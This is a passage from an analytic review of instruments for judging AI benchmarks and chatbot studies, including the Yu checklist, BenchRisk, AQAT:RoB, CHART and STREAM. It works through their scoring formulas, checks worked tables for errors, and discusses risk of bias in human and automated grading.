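Yu and colleagues' checklist has 37 items under ten recommendations. Eleven items concern which risks a benchmark covers, ten concern how it turns results into estimates of risk, and 16 concern whether its measurements relate to the real world. Raters mark each item as addressed, partly addressed or not addressed. The revised version also grades how much effort each item takes, since adding a sentence about untested risks is much easier than building a relationship with the communities a harm affects.

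They tried the 37-item checklist on the AIR 2024 benchmark, whose developers drew its risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Another AI model, GPT-4o, grades each answer as harmful compliance, an ambiguous response or a refusal, and the main score is the share of refusals. AIR 2024 fully met seven of the checklist's items, partly met 15 and did not meet the other 15.

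AIR 2024 did best on items that its developers could satisfy by describing their work clearly, and worst on items that called for further tests. Five of the seven items it fully met are statements in the paper about which risks it tests, how its coverage compares with that of earlier benchmarks, how it defines each harm, whose values decide what counts as harmful, and where the prompts came from. The other two are good documentation for repeating the work and a reported measure of how well the automated grader agrees with people. The unmet items include confidence intervals, conversations of more than one turn and a check for contamination.

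Seven out of 37 is a low count, but Yu and colleagues do not convert the marks into a grade. There are good reasons not to, because a count gives every omission the same weight. Some items, such as a portal where outsiders can submit new risks, would make a benchmark more useful in future without changing what today's score means, while missing confidence intervals affect every comparison a reader might make now.

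### Weighting refusals by what people ask

One of the checklist's more demanding items is to relate benchmark results to how often people make each kind of request. A 10% failure rate on a request that hardly anyone makes leads to fewer harmful answers than the same rate on a common one. Yu and colleagues estimate the number of harmful answers with a simple formula:

Calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

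They take the refusal rates from AIR 2024 and the shares from WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT interactions. The result is the expected share of all queries that lead to a harmful answer of that kind.

Two of the four rows in the revised paper's worked table do not follow from the formula. The row for violence and extremism lists a refusal rate of 0.806 and a result of 1,150 harmful answers per 100,000 queries, but the formula gives about 150. The row for sexual content lists a refusal rate of 0.848 and a result of 120, but the formula gives about 900. A larger table in the appendix shows that the two categories' refusal rates and results were swapped. The correct figures, which match the appendix's entries for Claude 3 Haiku, are as follows.

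| Category | Share of real queries | Refusal rate | Harmful answers per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 0.978 | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 0.951 | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 0.848 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 0.806 | 1,150 |

Sexual content appears about ten times as often as violent content. The appendix has this right, but the printed table and the sentence introducing it swap the two categories. Correcting the error reverses the table's main finding, but it remains true that two categories with similar refusal rates can differ tenfold in how often users would see a harmful answer.

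Yu and colleagues write that the weighting leaves the ranking of models unchanged. That is true within any one category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but across categories the ranking can depend on whether the claim is about a typical category or a typical query. On a plain average of the four refusal rates, Claude 3 Opus slightly outperforms the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, at 85% against 83%. Adding up the weighted results gives about 2,000 harmful answers per 100,000 queries for Opus and about 1,370 for Llama, because Opus refuses fewer of the sexual requests that dominate real use.

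The formula also relies on ecological validity, because it assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, most of which a language model wrote. Many of the sexual requests in WildChat might be for mild fiction, and complying with those would not be comparable to failing the benchmark. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat's users are not a representative sample and offer the results as an illustration rather than a precise estimate. The weighting also ignores severity, even though 120 answers that help extremists could easily do more damage than 1,150 sexual ones.

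To bring in severity, they estimate what copyright violations might cost a platform with about 1,000 daily users. They multiply five figures:

- GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate of 0.6% on copyright tests
- the 1% of real queries that are jailbreak attempts
- the 0.2% of alleged infringements that end in a lawsuit
- 3.65 million queries a year
- a typical award of $31,591

The product is about $14,000 a year, in line with their own rounded estimate of $10,000. The 1% is the weakest figure because it covers jailbreaks of every kind, and nobody has measured how many of them concern copyright.

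The revised paper also includes a trial benchmark on American teenagers' mental health, which shows how easily weighting can change what a figure measures. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol. The burdens differ because the authors assume that ChatGPT reaches 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%, a ratio of nearly 20 to one. Since the burden ratio is smaller than that, the formula implies that GPT-5.6 Sol's answers fell short by less on average, after allowing for severity. The figure of 14 could help a health agency decide which product to examine first, but anyone who used it to compare the models' safety would wrongly rank Claude Sonnet 5 as safer.

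### What a tick for construct validity establishes

A developer's tick beside "justify construct validity" on Bean and colleagues' checklist could mean either that the developer has given an argument or that the argument holds.

The wording favours the weaker meaning. To tick the four items under this heading, developers have to justify the benchmark's relevance, give a rationale for the tasks and metrics, compare the benchmark with similar ones and discuss its limits. They could do all of this and still be wrong. The same applies to the finding that 53.4% of papers presented evidence of validity. The reviewers had to judge whether the authors "directly address" construct validity, not whether they were right. One example that counted was authors suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better.

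There is also a case for the stronger meaning. Developers who follow the other seven recommendations have to run checks that could count against their claims. For example, an error analysis might show that models mostly fail because they misread the required format, which would weaken the claim that the benchmark measures reasoning. The 29 reviewers also judged separately whether each task and metric looked like a plausible measure of the phenomenon, so the review did include some expert judgement of validity. And a written argument gives critics something to test. GSM8K's developers said that its difficulty comes partly from reading comprehension, which let Bean and colleagues point out that the benchmark does not separate that skill from reasoning. Psychologists, too, refine their measures over many rounds of evidence and do not expect to settle validity for good.

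These are good reasons to trust a benchmark whose developers have run the checks and published favourable results, but they give less support to a ticked checklist item alone, because a developer can give a clear rationale without having collected any data.

Kearns, a co-author of Bean and colleagues' review, shows how data can undermine a plausible rationale. Psychologists often use factor models, which look for a few hidden abilities that would explain why people's scores on many tests rise and fall together. Kearns applied one to language models' results on a public leaderboard and found a dominant factor that seemed to mainly reflect model size. A developer could therefore argue convincingly that a test measures logical deduction when its scores mostly show which models are bigger. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores,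 and which allows for measurement error. It explained the results more simply than the factor model and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size and its performance.

An analysis like this needs results from many models on many tests, which the developers of a new benchmark do not have. They can still compare their results with those from a more realistic setting, as 23 of the 445 papers did. Without such evidence, the tick is best treated as a mark for reporting, which shows that readers can find the developers' reasoning and judge it.

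The distinction has legal consequences because the EU's AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks", as Bean, Hafner and colleagues note in *Measuring what matters* (2025), an online summary of the review. A company could use a completed checklist to show that it had considered whether its benchmark was appropriate, but the regulator would still need someone who understands the risk to judge whether the company's reasoning was sound. *AI Benchmarks*, a review of about 100 studies that also lists construct validity among the field's problems, reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that benchmarking may be poorly suited to giving policymakers the assurances they need.

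## The risk of a wrong decision: BenchRisk

BetterBench and the validity checklists mainly concern what a benchmark's developers did. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) consider how a benchmark could lead someone to make the wrong decision, such as whether a chatbot is safe enough to release. Their instrument, BenchRisk, scores how much of this risk the developers have removed.

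BetterBench defines a benchmark partly as a framework that researchers share to compare methods. McGregor and colleagues redefine it as something that users consult when making decisions. Researchers want open data so that they can repeat each other's work and see where a model fails, whereas someone deciding on a release needs a score that AI companies could not inflate and that makes sense without a close reading of the paper.

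The method comes from reliability engineering and information security. Engineers who study plane crashes consider the pilot as well as the plane, and BenchRisk likewise covers users who misread a sound result. Its procedure follows guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on assessing security risks, but replaces the term "threats" with "failure modes" because a benchmark can mislead people without anyone attacking it.

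### Failure modes and mitigations

A failure mode is a way a benchmark could give its users faulty information for a real decision. BenchRisk lists 57 failure modes and 196 mitigations, which are steps that make a failure less likely or less severe. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) published an early version of the list in *AILUMINATE* as a questionnaire, with answers for their own benchmark, AILuminate. The benchmark is MLCommons' test of how chatbots respond to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm.

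Each failure mode belongs to one of five dimensions.

| Dimension | What can go wrong | Example of a failure mode | Example of a mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Scores have a bias that users do not know about | Prompt writers use a language model, which may favour some of the models tested | The benchmark's authors write every prompt themselves |
| Comprehensiveness | Users believe the benchmark covers something it does not | The task is too broad for any set of prompts to cover | The authors narrow the benchmark's scope |
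| Consistency | Scores vary too much for their purpose | There are too few prompts to reveal rare but critical failures | The authors use a statistical analysis to set the number of prompts |
| Intelligibility | Users misunderstand what a score means | Users do not read the disclaimers | The authors revise the display until users can explain the limitations |
| Longevity | The benchmark becomes less reliable over time | AI developers can run the benchmark as often as they like | The authors do not offer evaluation on demand |

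McGregor and colleagues built the list by working through benchmarks one at a time. They began with version 0.5 of MLCommons' safety benchmark, whose developers had recorded problems that could give people a false sense of safety. They then moved to its successor, AILuminate, and to BBQ, a social bias benchmark. BetterBench's criteria added five failure modes and 19 mitigations. By the time they reached TruthfulQA, AIR 2024 and GPQA, they were finding far fewer new entries, so they scored the remaining benchmarks in parallel.

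### How the score works

The BenchRisk team estimated a severity between 0 and 1 for every failure mode. A severity of 0.75 or more is "catastrophic", meaning that the failure could immediately and permanently make the benchmark useless. Lower bands cover significant, moderate and minor damage. Every failure mode also starts with a likelihood of 1, as if it were certain to happen. The risk is the severity multiplied by the likelihood.

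Each mitigation that a benchmark's authors have adopted then reduces the likelihood, the severity or both by a set proportion. The benchmark earns the difference between the initial risk and what remains:

Risk removed = s − s × (1 − a₁)(1 − b₁) × (1 − a₂)(1 − b₂) × …

Here s is the initial severity, a₁ is the proportion by which the first mitigation cuts the likelihood, and b₁ is the proportion by which it cuts the severity. The second mitigation has a₂ and b₂, and so on.

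In an example from the paper, the failure mode is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like and adjust a model until its score improves. This failure mode has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate does not allow evaluation on demand, which cuts the likelihood by 0.7 and leaves the severity unchanged. The questionnaire lists only this mitigation, but suppose a second one, such as a yearly limit on tests per company, halved the likelihood.

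| Mitigations adopted | Likelihood | Severity | Remaining risk | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |
| No evaluation on demand | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| No evaluation on demand and a yearly limit | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.68 |

The paper rounds the 0.56 to 0.6. The yearly limit would add 0.40 points on its own, but it adds only 0.12 here because it applies only to the risk remaining after the first mitigation.

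Benchmarks can deal with the same failure mode in different ways. If an AI company obtained the software that grades a safety benchmark, it could build the grader into its product, block every answer that the grader would mark as unsafe and get a perfect score. This failure mode has a severity of 0.9. AILuminate earns 0.7 points because its grader is secret. WinoGrande, a test of whether models can work out what a pronoun refers to, earns 0.8 because it checks answers against a key, which has no legitimate use inside a product.

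BenchRisk adds up the points for all the failure modes in a dimension and converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 0 means the authors have mitigated none of the risk, and 100 means they have mitigated all the known risk.

### What the scores show

McGregor and colleagues scored 26 benchmarks, mostly from public documents, with two reviewers agreeing on each score. The table shows the scores for five of the benchmarks and the average for all 26.

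| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 | 51 |
| ARC-AGI-Private | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 | 44 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 | 5 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 | 11 |
| AIR 2024 (AIRBench) | 4 | 33 | 43 | 43 | 45 | 34 | 4 |
| Average of all 26 | 12 | 46 | 40 | 54 | 48 | 40 | |

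The minimum matters because a single failure can mislead someone. A large number of prompts doesn't help a user who misunderstands what the test covers. The mean can also hide large differences. GPQA and MMLU are only three points apart on average, but GPQA scores almost twice as high for correctness and MMLU almost twice as high for consistency.

Longevity is by far the weakest dimension. Eighteen of the 26 benchmarks score 10 or less, and six of those score 0. McGregor and colleagues attribute this more to the benchmark developers' goals than to poor design. Most of the developers are academic researchers, whose field strongly encourages them to publish their data so that others can repeat the work, but public data are prone to contamination.

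The two exceptions keep their test items private. ARC-AGI-Private is the restricted version of a puzzle benchmark, and its organisers have used it for competitions, where entrants must not have the answers. For AILuminate, MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 private ones for the official test. Outsiders cannot check the private prompts for mistakes. McGregor and colleagues accept that openness may serve science better, and recommend their mitigations only for benchmarks meant to inform real decisions. In a podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Sobering Up on AI Progress w/ Dr. Sean McGregor*, McGregor says a benchmark's authors can also keep replacing its data.

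A low longevity score does not always count against a result. If a company tested a model on the day a benchmark came out, the model could not have trained on the published items. The benchmark's later decay would not affect that result, but the low longevity score would still lower the benchmark's mean score and would often be its minimum.

Comprehensiveness is the next weakest dimension. It depends on how well the prompts cover the benchmark's stated scope, so a narrow benchmark can do well. RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce toxic text, ties for the highest comprehensiveness score, at 59, even though its mean of 25 is the second lowest overall. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks had no mitigation for the risk of defining their task too broadly.

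### The top scorer and its authors

AILuminate has the highest mean, 13 points ahead of the next benchmark. Six of BenchRisk's 11 authors, including McGregor, also helped write AILuminate's technical report. The BenchRisk paper discloses this overlap by marking AILuminate with an asterisk, and it also marks BBQ and MLCommons' version 0.5. For three benchmarks, apparently the same three, the benchmark's own authors entered the scores, and the BenchRisk team then confirmed them.

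The two projects also share a history. According to MLCommons' *Resources* page, participants in AILuminate's working group helped to develop a precursor of BenchRisk with the UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit safety organisation. AILuminate's developers were meanwhile trying to fix the problems of version 0.5, which were also the first entries on BenchRisk's list. AILuminate's good result is therefore unsurprising.

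This does not mean that the BenchRisk team favoured its own work. Version 0.5 has a mean of only 41, BBQ scores 0 for longevity, and AILuminate's developers may well have solved problems that others ignored. But the order in which the team worked through the benchmarks could have influenced the scores. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they spent more time on the early benchmarks and probably covered their mitigations more fully. They also say they may have missed failure modes that only later benchmarks have, which would have the opposite effect. Nobody has measured either effect, so AILuminate's lead is weak evidence that it is the most reliable of the 26 benchmarks.

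At least one of AILuminate's early answers looks wrong. In the questionnaire, its developers report that the grader has a reliably low "false reject" rate, meaning that it seldom marks acceptable answers as unacceptable. Elsewhere in the same report, Ghosh and colleagues write that this rate is high because they designed the grader to miss as few unsafe answers as possible. The questionnaire was a pre-release version, so the final score may not include this point. This discrepancy shows why outsiders should check such answers, especially as BenchRisk plans to rely on developers' statements without asking for evidence.

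### How much the numbers can bear

The severities and the effects of mitigations are expert estimates. The severity of 0.8 for unlimited testing isn't based on a count of how often it has ruined a benchmark, and no one measured how much banning evaluation on demand reduces the problem. If the ban cut the likelihood by 0.3 instead of 0.7, AILuminate would gain 0.24 points instead of 0.56. The starting likelihood is deliberately set to the worst case of 1, so preventing a rare failure can add as many points as preventing a common one. Yu and colleagues also want safety benchmarks to multiply severity by likelihood, but with probabilities calibrated to how often the harm occurs.

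Expert estimates can still help a developer decide what to fix first. Most people would agree that leaking the answers is worse than confusing readers with a poor chart, even if they could not defend a particular number for either. The estimates are less suited to distinguishing between benchmarks with similar scores, particularly since five raters who assessed BBQ agreed only moderately on which mitigations it had.

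The formula also treats mitigations as independent, so each removes its full share of the remaining risk. But some overlap almost completely. For example, one failure mode is a grader that performs poorly on all models. One mitigation for it is that the grader compares answers with a list of correct ones, and another is that the benchmark has single correct answers and checks responses against such a list. A multiple-choice test could claim both. If each cut the likelihood by 70%, the formula would leave 9% of the risk, but if the second added nothing to the first, 30% would remain. Other mitigations may work only in combination. A canary string, for instance, does little unless someone tests models for it.

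A perfect score would cover only the failure modes on the list. ARC-AGI-Private shows how a benchmark can fail in a way that the list omits. Its organisers limited testing, so the failure mode of unlimited runs did not apply. But competitors made about 10,000 evaluations over four years, and the organisers came to suspect that entries had become fitted to the test. McGregor and colleagues proposed a new failure mode in response, and anyone can propose others through the project's public repository. Each addition can lower the score of an unchanged benchmark, so scores are comparable only if they use the same version of the list.

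### Compared with a risk-of-bias judgement

BenchRisk is closer to RoB 2 than BetterBench is, because its reviewers must link every flaw to a way it could mislead someone. Both frameworks reward a documented design process, but BetterBench does so because it is good practice, while BenchRisk does so because it helps peer reviewers find problems the authors overlooked. BenchRisk's correctness dimension is the closest to risk of bias, since it covers contamination, faulty graders and other causes of systematic error.

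The other dimensions go beyond bias. Consistency is mostly about what GRADE calls imprecision, and comprehensiveness overlaps with content validity and indirectness. Intelligibility concerns how readers interpret the results, which RoB 2 does not assess. This breadth suits BenchRisk's purpose, but a benchmark can earn points without becoming more accurate. For example, if its authors state prominently that their idea of harmful content reflects one culture, users are less likely to draw the wrong conclusion, but any cultural bias in the scores remains.

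BenchRisk's minimum resembles RoB 2's rule that a single domain at high risk makes the overall judgement high risk, but BenchRisk sums the points within each dimension. A benchmark that removed nine of ten equally severe risks in a dimension and ignored the tenth would score 90 on that dimension, even if the tenth risk was the one that misled its users.

The largest difference from RoB 2 is that BenchRisk, like BetterBench, rates a benchmark rather than a single result. Suppose two companies test their chatbots on AILuminate, and one has broken the licence by training on the practice prompts. That company's result is at much higher risk of bias, but AILuminate's BenchRisk score is 74 in both cases. The score also doesn't show how certain a particular grade is. AILuminate grades chatbots on a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent", and Ghosh and colleagues warn that the margin of error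 around a result can span several grades.

BenchRisk also leaves out what companies later do with the results, such as presenting a score as evidence for something the benchmark's authors never claimed to measure. In the interview with Into AI Safety, McGregor explained that BenchRisk examines a benchmark's documentation and assumes its authors acted in good faith.

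## Risk of bias in the strict sense: the Alberta tool for chatbot studies

Unlike BenchRisk, a risk-of-bias tool has to rate what happened in a particular study. The first such tool for chatbots, AQAT:RoB, comes from medicine. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) presents it for studies where people judge a language model's answers to free-text questions. Typically, researchers put a few dozen health questions to a chatbot and have doctors rate the answers.

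Until then, reviewers had little to help them assess risk of bias in these studies. Cabello, Ruiz Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies*, found 46 tools in a search up to April 2024. Of these, 26 were reporting guides. Only two dealt with risk of bias, both were still protocols, and neither was meant for chatbots.

### Borrowing from diagnostic tests

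Some reviewers adapted QUADAS-2, a risk-of-bias tool for studies of diagnostic tests. In these studies, patients take the test being evaluated (the index test), and researchers compare the results with a reference standard, the best available way to tell who has the disease.

Gendler, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, adapted these parts for a review of 35 articles. Patient selection became the selection of test cases, and the risk of bias was high if the cases were too simple to reflect real practice. The index test became the chatbot and how researchers ran it, including the prompts, the number of runs, the grading rules and any rewording of prompts after seeing the results. The reference standard became the source of the correct answers, such as a clinical guideline or an expert panel.

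The analogy works quite well, but the adapted tool mixes bias with reporting. Test cases also counted as high risk if a paper did not report them, and the index-test domain covered whether the paper gave the model's version and release date.

Other borrowed tools fitted worse. Ye and colleagues describe a review that assessed 168 studies with the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale, a tool for non-randomised studies. The reviewers rated only 40 as low risk and acknowledged that the scale had limited relevance to chatbots.

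### Five domains and nine subdomains

AQAT:RoB has five domains, which cover a chatbot study in order from the questions to the outcomes. The table describes the bias in each subdomain in plain words, with an example based on the tool's guidance.

| Domain | Subdomain | Bias it guards against | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Source | Questions unlike those in real use | Researchers write the questions for a chatbot meant for patients |
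| Questions | Selection | An unrepresentative sample of questions | Researchers keep only short questions to save computing costs |
| Questions | Manipulation | Changes that make the task easier | Researchers correct patients' spelling or split up a complicated question |
| Reference answers | Source | A wrong or unrealistic standard | Researchers write model answers far more thorough than a doctor's usual reply |
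| Reference answers | Selection | A standard that favours one style | Several answers are acceptable, but researchers always choose the most detailed |
| Model answers | Selection | Untypical answers | Researchers generate five answers and have only the best one rated |
| Evaluators | Selection | Judges unsuited to the quality they rate | Doctors rate empathy, which patients may perceive differently |
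| Evaluators | Blinding | Ratings that reflect opinions about AI | Evaluators who distrust chatbots know which answers a chatbot wrote |
| Outcomes | Performance metrics | A measure that does not match the study's aim | Researchers want concise summaries but score conversational tone |

The question domain also covers whether the model saw the questions in training, in which case a good score may reflect memorization. Ye and colleagues want more evidence of blinding than a statement that the researchers removed the labels, because evaluators can recognize a chatbot by its style. They suggest asking the evaluators to guess which answers came from AI.

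These problems are still common. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* tested five public chatbots on 61 questions that the researchers wrote themselves. It recommends that future studies generate answers repeatedly, use real users' questions and blind the evaluators where feasible. Each recommendation corresponds to a subdomain of AQAT:RoB.

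Blinding clearly concerns bias, but some of the other subdomains go beyond bias as RoB 2 defines it. A study that uses researchers' questions may accurately measure how well a chatbot answers researchers, but the result may not apply to patients, a problem GRADE treats as indirectness. A metric that does not match the study's aim is a problem of construct validity. A reviewer who used AQAT:RoB within GRADE would have to avoid lowering the certainty of the evidence twice for one flaw.

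### From nine ratings to one judgement

The reviewer rates each subdomain as low, high or unclear risk of bias. The reviewer uses prompts called "supports for judgment" to decide what to look for, such as how many answers the model generated for each question and how the researchers chose among them. The tool has no algorithm for turning the findings into a rating.

Reviewers using the Alberta tool choose "unclear" when reporting is missing, partial or poor. RoB 2 is more flexible, because reviewers can sometimes answer "probably yes" even when a report doesn't give the relevant information. The Alberta rule involves less guesswork, but it can leave a reviewer with many "unclear" ratings and little idea of which studies to believe.

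Ye and colleagues leave the overall judgement to the user because the right threshold may depend on the purpose. Unblinded evaluators could ruin a comparison between a chatbot and doctors, but they matter less to someone who only wants to know whether the chatbot ever recommends a lethal dose. Ye and colleagues expect that one high-risk domain will usually make the whole study high risk, as in RoB 2. Because the decision is left to the user, two reviewers can agree on all nine ratings and still reach opposite conclusions about the study. A review team could avoid this by setting its own rule before it starts.

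A harder problem is that evaluators in the pilot filled in one form per study. Suppose doctors rate a chatbot's answers for both accuracy and empathy. Under the tool's guidance, they are suitable judges of accuracy but perhaps not of empathy, so the risk of bias from evaluators should be rated low for accuracy and high for empathy. RoB 2 avoids this problem by requiring a separate assessment of each result. Users of AQAT:RoB could do the same by completing a form for each outcome.

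### How the Alberta group developed the tool

The group first searched the medical database PubMed for an existing tool. It repeated the search twice during 2025 and found none; most results were about using language models to assess other studies' risk of bias. It then used three systematic reviews of chatbot studies to identify common problems. The first draft of its tool, which also borrowed from RoB 2, QUADAS-2 and two other tools, had seven domains and 12 possible sources of bias.

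Nineteen panellists rated the draft in a modified Delphi process, in which experts give their views separately before they meet. The panel included eight clinicians, eight computer scientists, four methodologists and two patient partners, with some people in more than one role. They scored each item from 1 (not a potential source of bias) to 5 (a high potential source). Any item that more than half the panel scored 1 or 2 would be dropped. No items were dropped, and the group reworded five.

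Sixteen people then attended an online consensus meeting in May 2025, where each item needed a unanimous vote. They decided to describe the types of bias only in general terms so that the tool would suit many kinds of study.

For the pilot, the group drew 16 studies at random from the 319 in the three reviews. Four physicians tested the tool without training, with two rating each study independently. Their agreement passed the threshold the group set in advance, with a kappa of 0.70 for the final version, so the group held no further rounds. The pilot tested whether raters agree, not whether studies rated high-risk have wrong results. Most of the panel came from Alberta, and the group wants researchers elsewhere to test the tool.

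### Why two domains lost their ratings

When Ye and colleagues submitted the paper in November 2025, AQAT:RoB still had seven domains, including one for reporting and one called "other". After peer review, the steering committee proposed listing reporting and conflicts of interest as "additional considerations" instead of rating them. The whole panel voted in favour in February 2026, which left the current five domains and nine subdomains.

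The committee argued that neither poor reporting nor a financial interest is a mechanism of bias. Poor reporting can leave a reviewer unsure, but it does not change a result. A financial interest may predict bias, but it can affect a result only through something else, such as the choice of questions. If a company's researchers choose easy questions for its chatbot, the study already gets a high-risk rating for question selection, and a second one for funding would count the same flaw twice. *Risk of bias assessment tools often addressed items not related to risk*, a study of 230 appraisal tools, found that many of them covered things other than bias.

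The argument for keeping a rating is that a reviewer can assess only the mechanisms of bias that a paper reveals. A company could test its chatbot on three sets of questions and publish only the best result, and the paper might receive nine low risk-of-bias ratings. A reviewer who knew who paid for the study would at least have a reason to look for a study plan published in advance.

The change also removed more than reporting quality. The "additional considerations" include missing data and the selective publication of outcomes, two of RoB 2's five domains. Suppose a chatbot fails to respond to the 10 longest of 100 questions and gets 81 of the other 90 right. Its accuracy is 90% if the researchers leave out the failures and 81% if they count them as wrong. Missing answers can therefore bias a result even if the paper describes them fully. The outcomes domain still covers whether the researchers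 chose their outcomes in advance, but none of the nine subdomains is about missing answers. The committee's reasoning justifies removing completeness of reporting from the ratings, but the tool should probably have a separate subdomain for missing answers.

### CHART and STREAM: standards for disclosure

Reporting standards have the more modest aim of letting readers find out what a study did. The main one for chatbot health advice is CHART, which has 12 items and 39 subitems and was developed with a Delphi panel of 531 people, according to Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*. Their earlier review of 137 studies had shown the need for it, because fewer than 40% reported basics such as the date of the queries or the number of prompts.

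Huo and colleagues state that CHART is not a tool for critical appraisal. For example, authors satisfy one subitem by reporting whether the evaluators were blinded to the chatbot's identity, even if the evaluators were not blinded.

| What the paper says | CHART subitem | Likely AQAT:RoB rating for blinding |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators knew which answers came from the chatbot | Met | High risk |
| Nothing about blinding | Not met | Unclear |
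| Evaluators did not know, and could not guess when asked | Met | Low risk |

A study can therefore complete the CHART checklist and still have obvious weaknesses. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* followed CHART and lists all its prompts, so a reviewer can read them. But the 20 questions came from clinical guidelines, and the reviewer would still have to judge whether patients ask questions like these.

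STREAM is a similar standard for AI companies' safety reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published version 1, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in August 2025. It covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria range from the number of test items to the evidence that would have changed the company's conclusion. A report earns 1 point, half a point or none on each. Information counts only if it appears in the report itself, although a company can withhold dangerous details if an independent party has seen and vouches for them.

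McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", and that nobody should use the score directly to judge whether a model is safe.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria rather than STREAM's 28, probably because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23, but individual evaluations did much worse.

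| Model report | Best-reported evaluation: criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation (the effort made to draw out the model's full ability) or the findings that would have overturned its conclusions. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues also chose these reports because they were relatively detailed, so other companies' reports at the time were probably less complete.

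### Rating a benchmark, a run or a claim

One test in these reports shows why it matters what a rating applies to. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is a benchmark of questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI ran an early variant with one correct choice per question on o3 and its predecessor o1, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio later ran both in its recommended format, which requires identifying every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

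SecureBio's run suggests that o3 was better than o1 at solving virology problems, but someone who saw only OpenAI's run might claim that it was not. Reed and colleagues think scores on OpenAI's easier format may have reached their ceiling. A rating of the benchmark's design could not have revealed this, because the difference lay mostly in how each organisation ran the benchmark. OpenAI had disclosed the format, so reporting it better would not have prevented the mistake either, though explaining its implications might have.

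There are thus three things to rate: the benchmark, one run of it on one model, and one claim drawn from that run. A claim can fail even when the benchmark and the run are sound. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* guards against this by stating that its results describe public chatbots during one period and are not evidence about patients' outcomes. Another common problem is that the tested models are old. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, found that in 185 of 3,868 papers from 2026, the most capable model tested was GPT-3.5 or older. Such a paper may be accurate about the models it tested, but it is weak evidence of what AI can do now.

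| Instrument | What it rates | Main notion of quality |
|---|---|---|
| BetterBench | Benchmark | Good practice |
| Bean and colleagues' checklist | Benchmark, including its developers' claims | Construct validity, mostly as argued |
| Yu and colleagues' checklist | Benchmark | Construct validity, including coverage of risks |
| BenchRisk | Benchmark, as a basis for decisions | Risk of misleading users |
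| CHART | Report of a run | Reporting quality |
| STREAM | Report of a run, and of the claim drawn from it | Reporting quality |
| Adapted QUADAS-2 | Run | Risk of bias, mixed with reporting |
| AQAT:RoB | Run, and the questions used in it | Risk of bias, with some indirectness and construct validity |
| RoB 2 | One result of one trial | Risk of bias |
| GRADE | Claim, given all the relevant studies | Certainty of evidence |

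AQAT:RoB covers two levels, the benchmark and the run, because chatbot researchers often write their own questions. Its question and reference-answer domains cover what would be the benchmark in other evaluations, and its model-answer and evaluator domains cover the run. None of the instruments made for AI rates how well the evidence supports a claim. STREAM comes closest, but only by requiring companies to explain their conclusions.

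### What automatically graded safety tests would need

AQAT:RoB does not cover most of the tests that AI companies use as safety evidence, because software grades them. Software grading causes few difficulties when a test has an answer key. But open-ended tests have many possible correct responses, and objective grading criteria can be hard to define, according to NAAIMES (2026), an international network that publishes guidance on AI evaluation. For example, a grader may have to decide whether an answer about explosives is harmful.

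The evaluator domain would need the most work. STREAM's criteria are a starting point, since they cover which model does the grading, how it works and whether anyone compared it with human graders. A risk-of-bias tool would also have to check whether the grader makes more mistakes on some models than on others. Suppose two chatbots each give unsafe answers to 10% of prompts. If the grader misses a fifth of the first chatbot's unsafe answers and half of the second's, their measured rates will be 8% and 5%, and the second will look safer. Hiding the chatbots' names from the grader would not prevent this if it misses more of the second's unsafe answers because they are phrased more politely.

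Repeating the grading would not reveal the problem either. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for reporting evaluations in high-stakes fields, shows how much an AI grader's scores vary over 15 runs, alongside the variation among human reviewers. This helps readers judge precision, but a grader that makes the same mistake in all 15 runs will still look consistent.

The reference-answer domain would have to cover the policy that defines an unsafe answer, because many safety tests have no reference answers. Reviewers would need to know who wrote the policy and whether the developer changed it after seeing the results.

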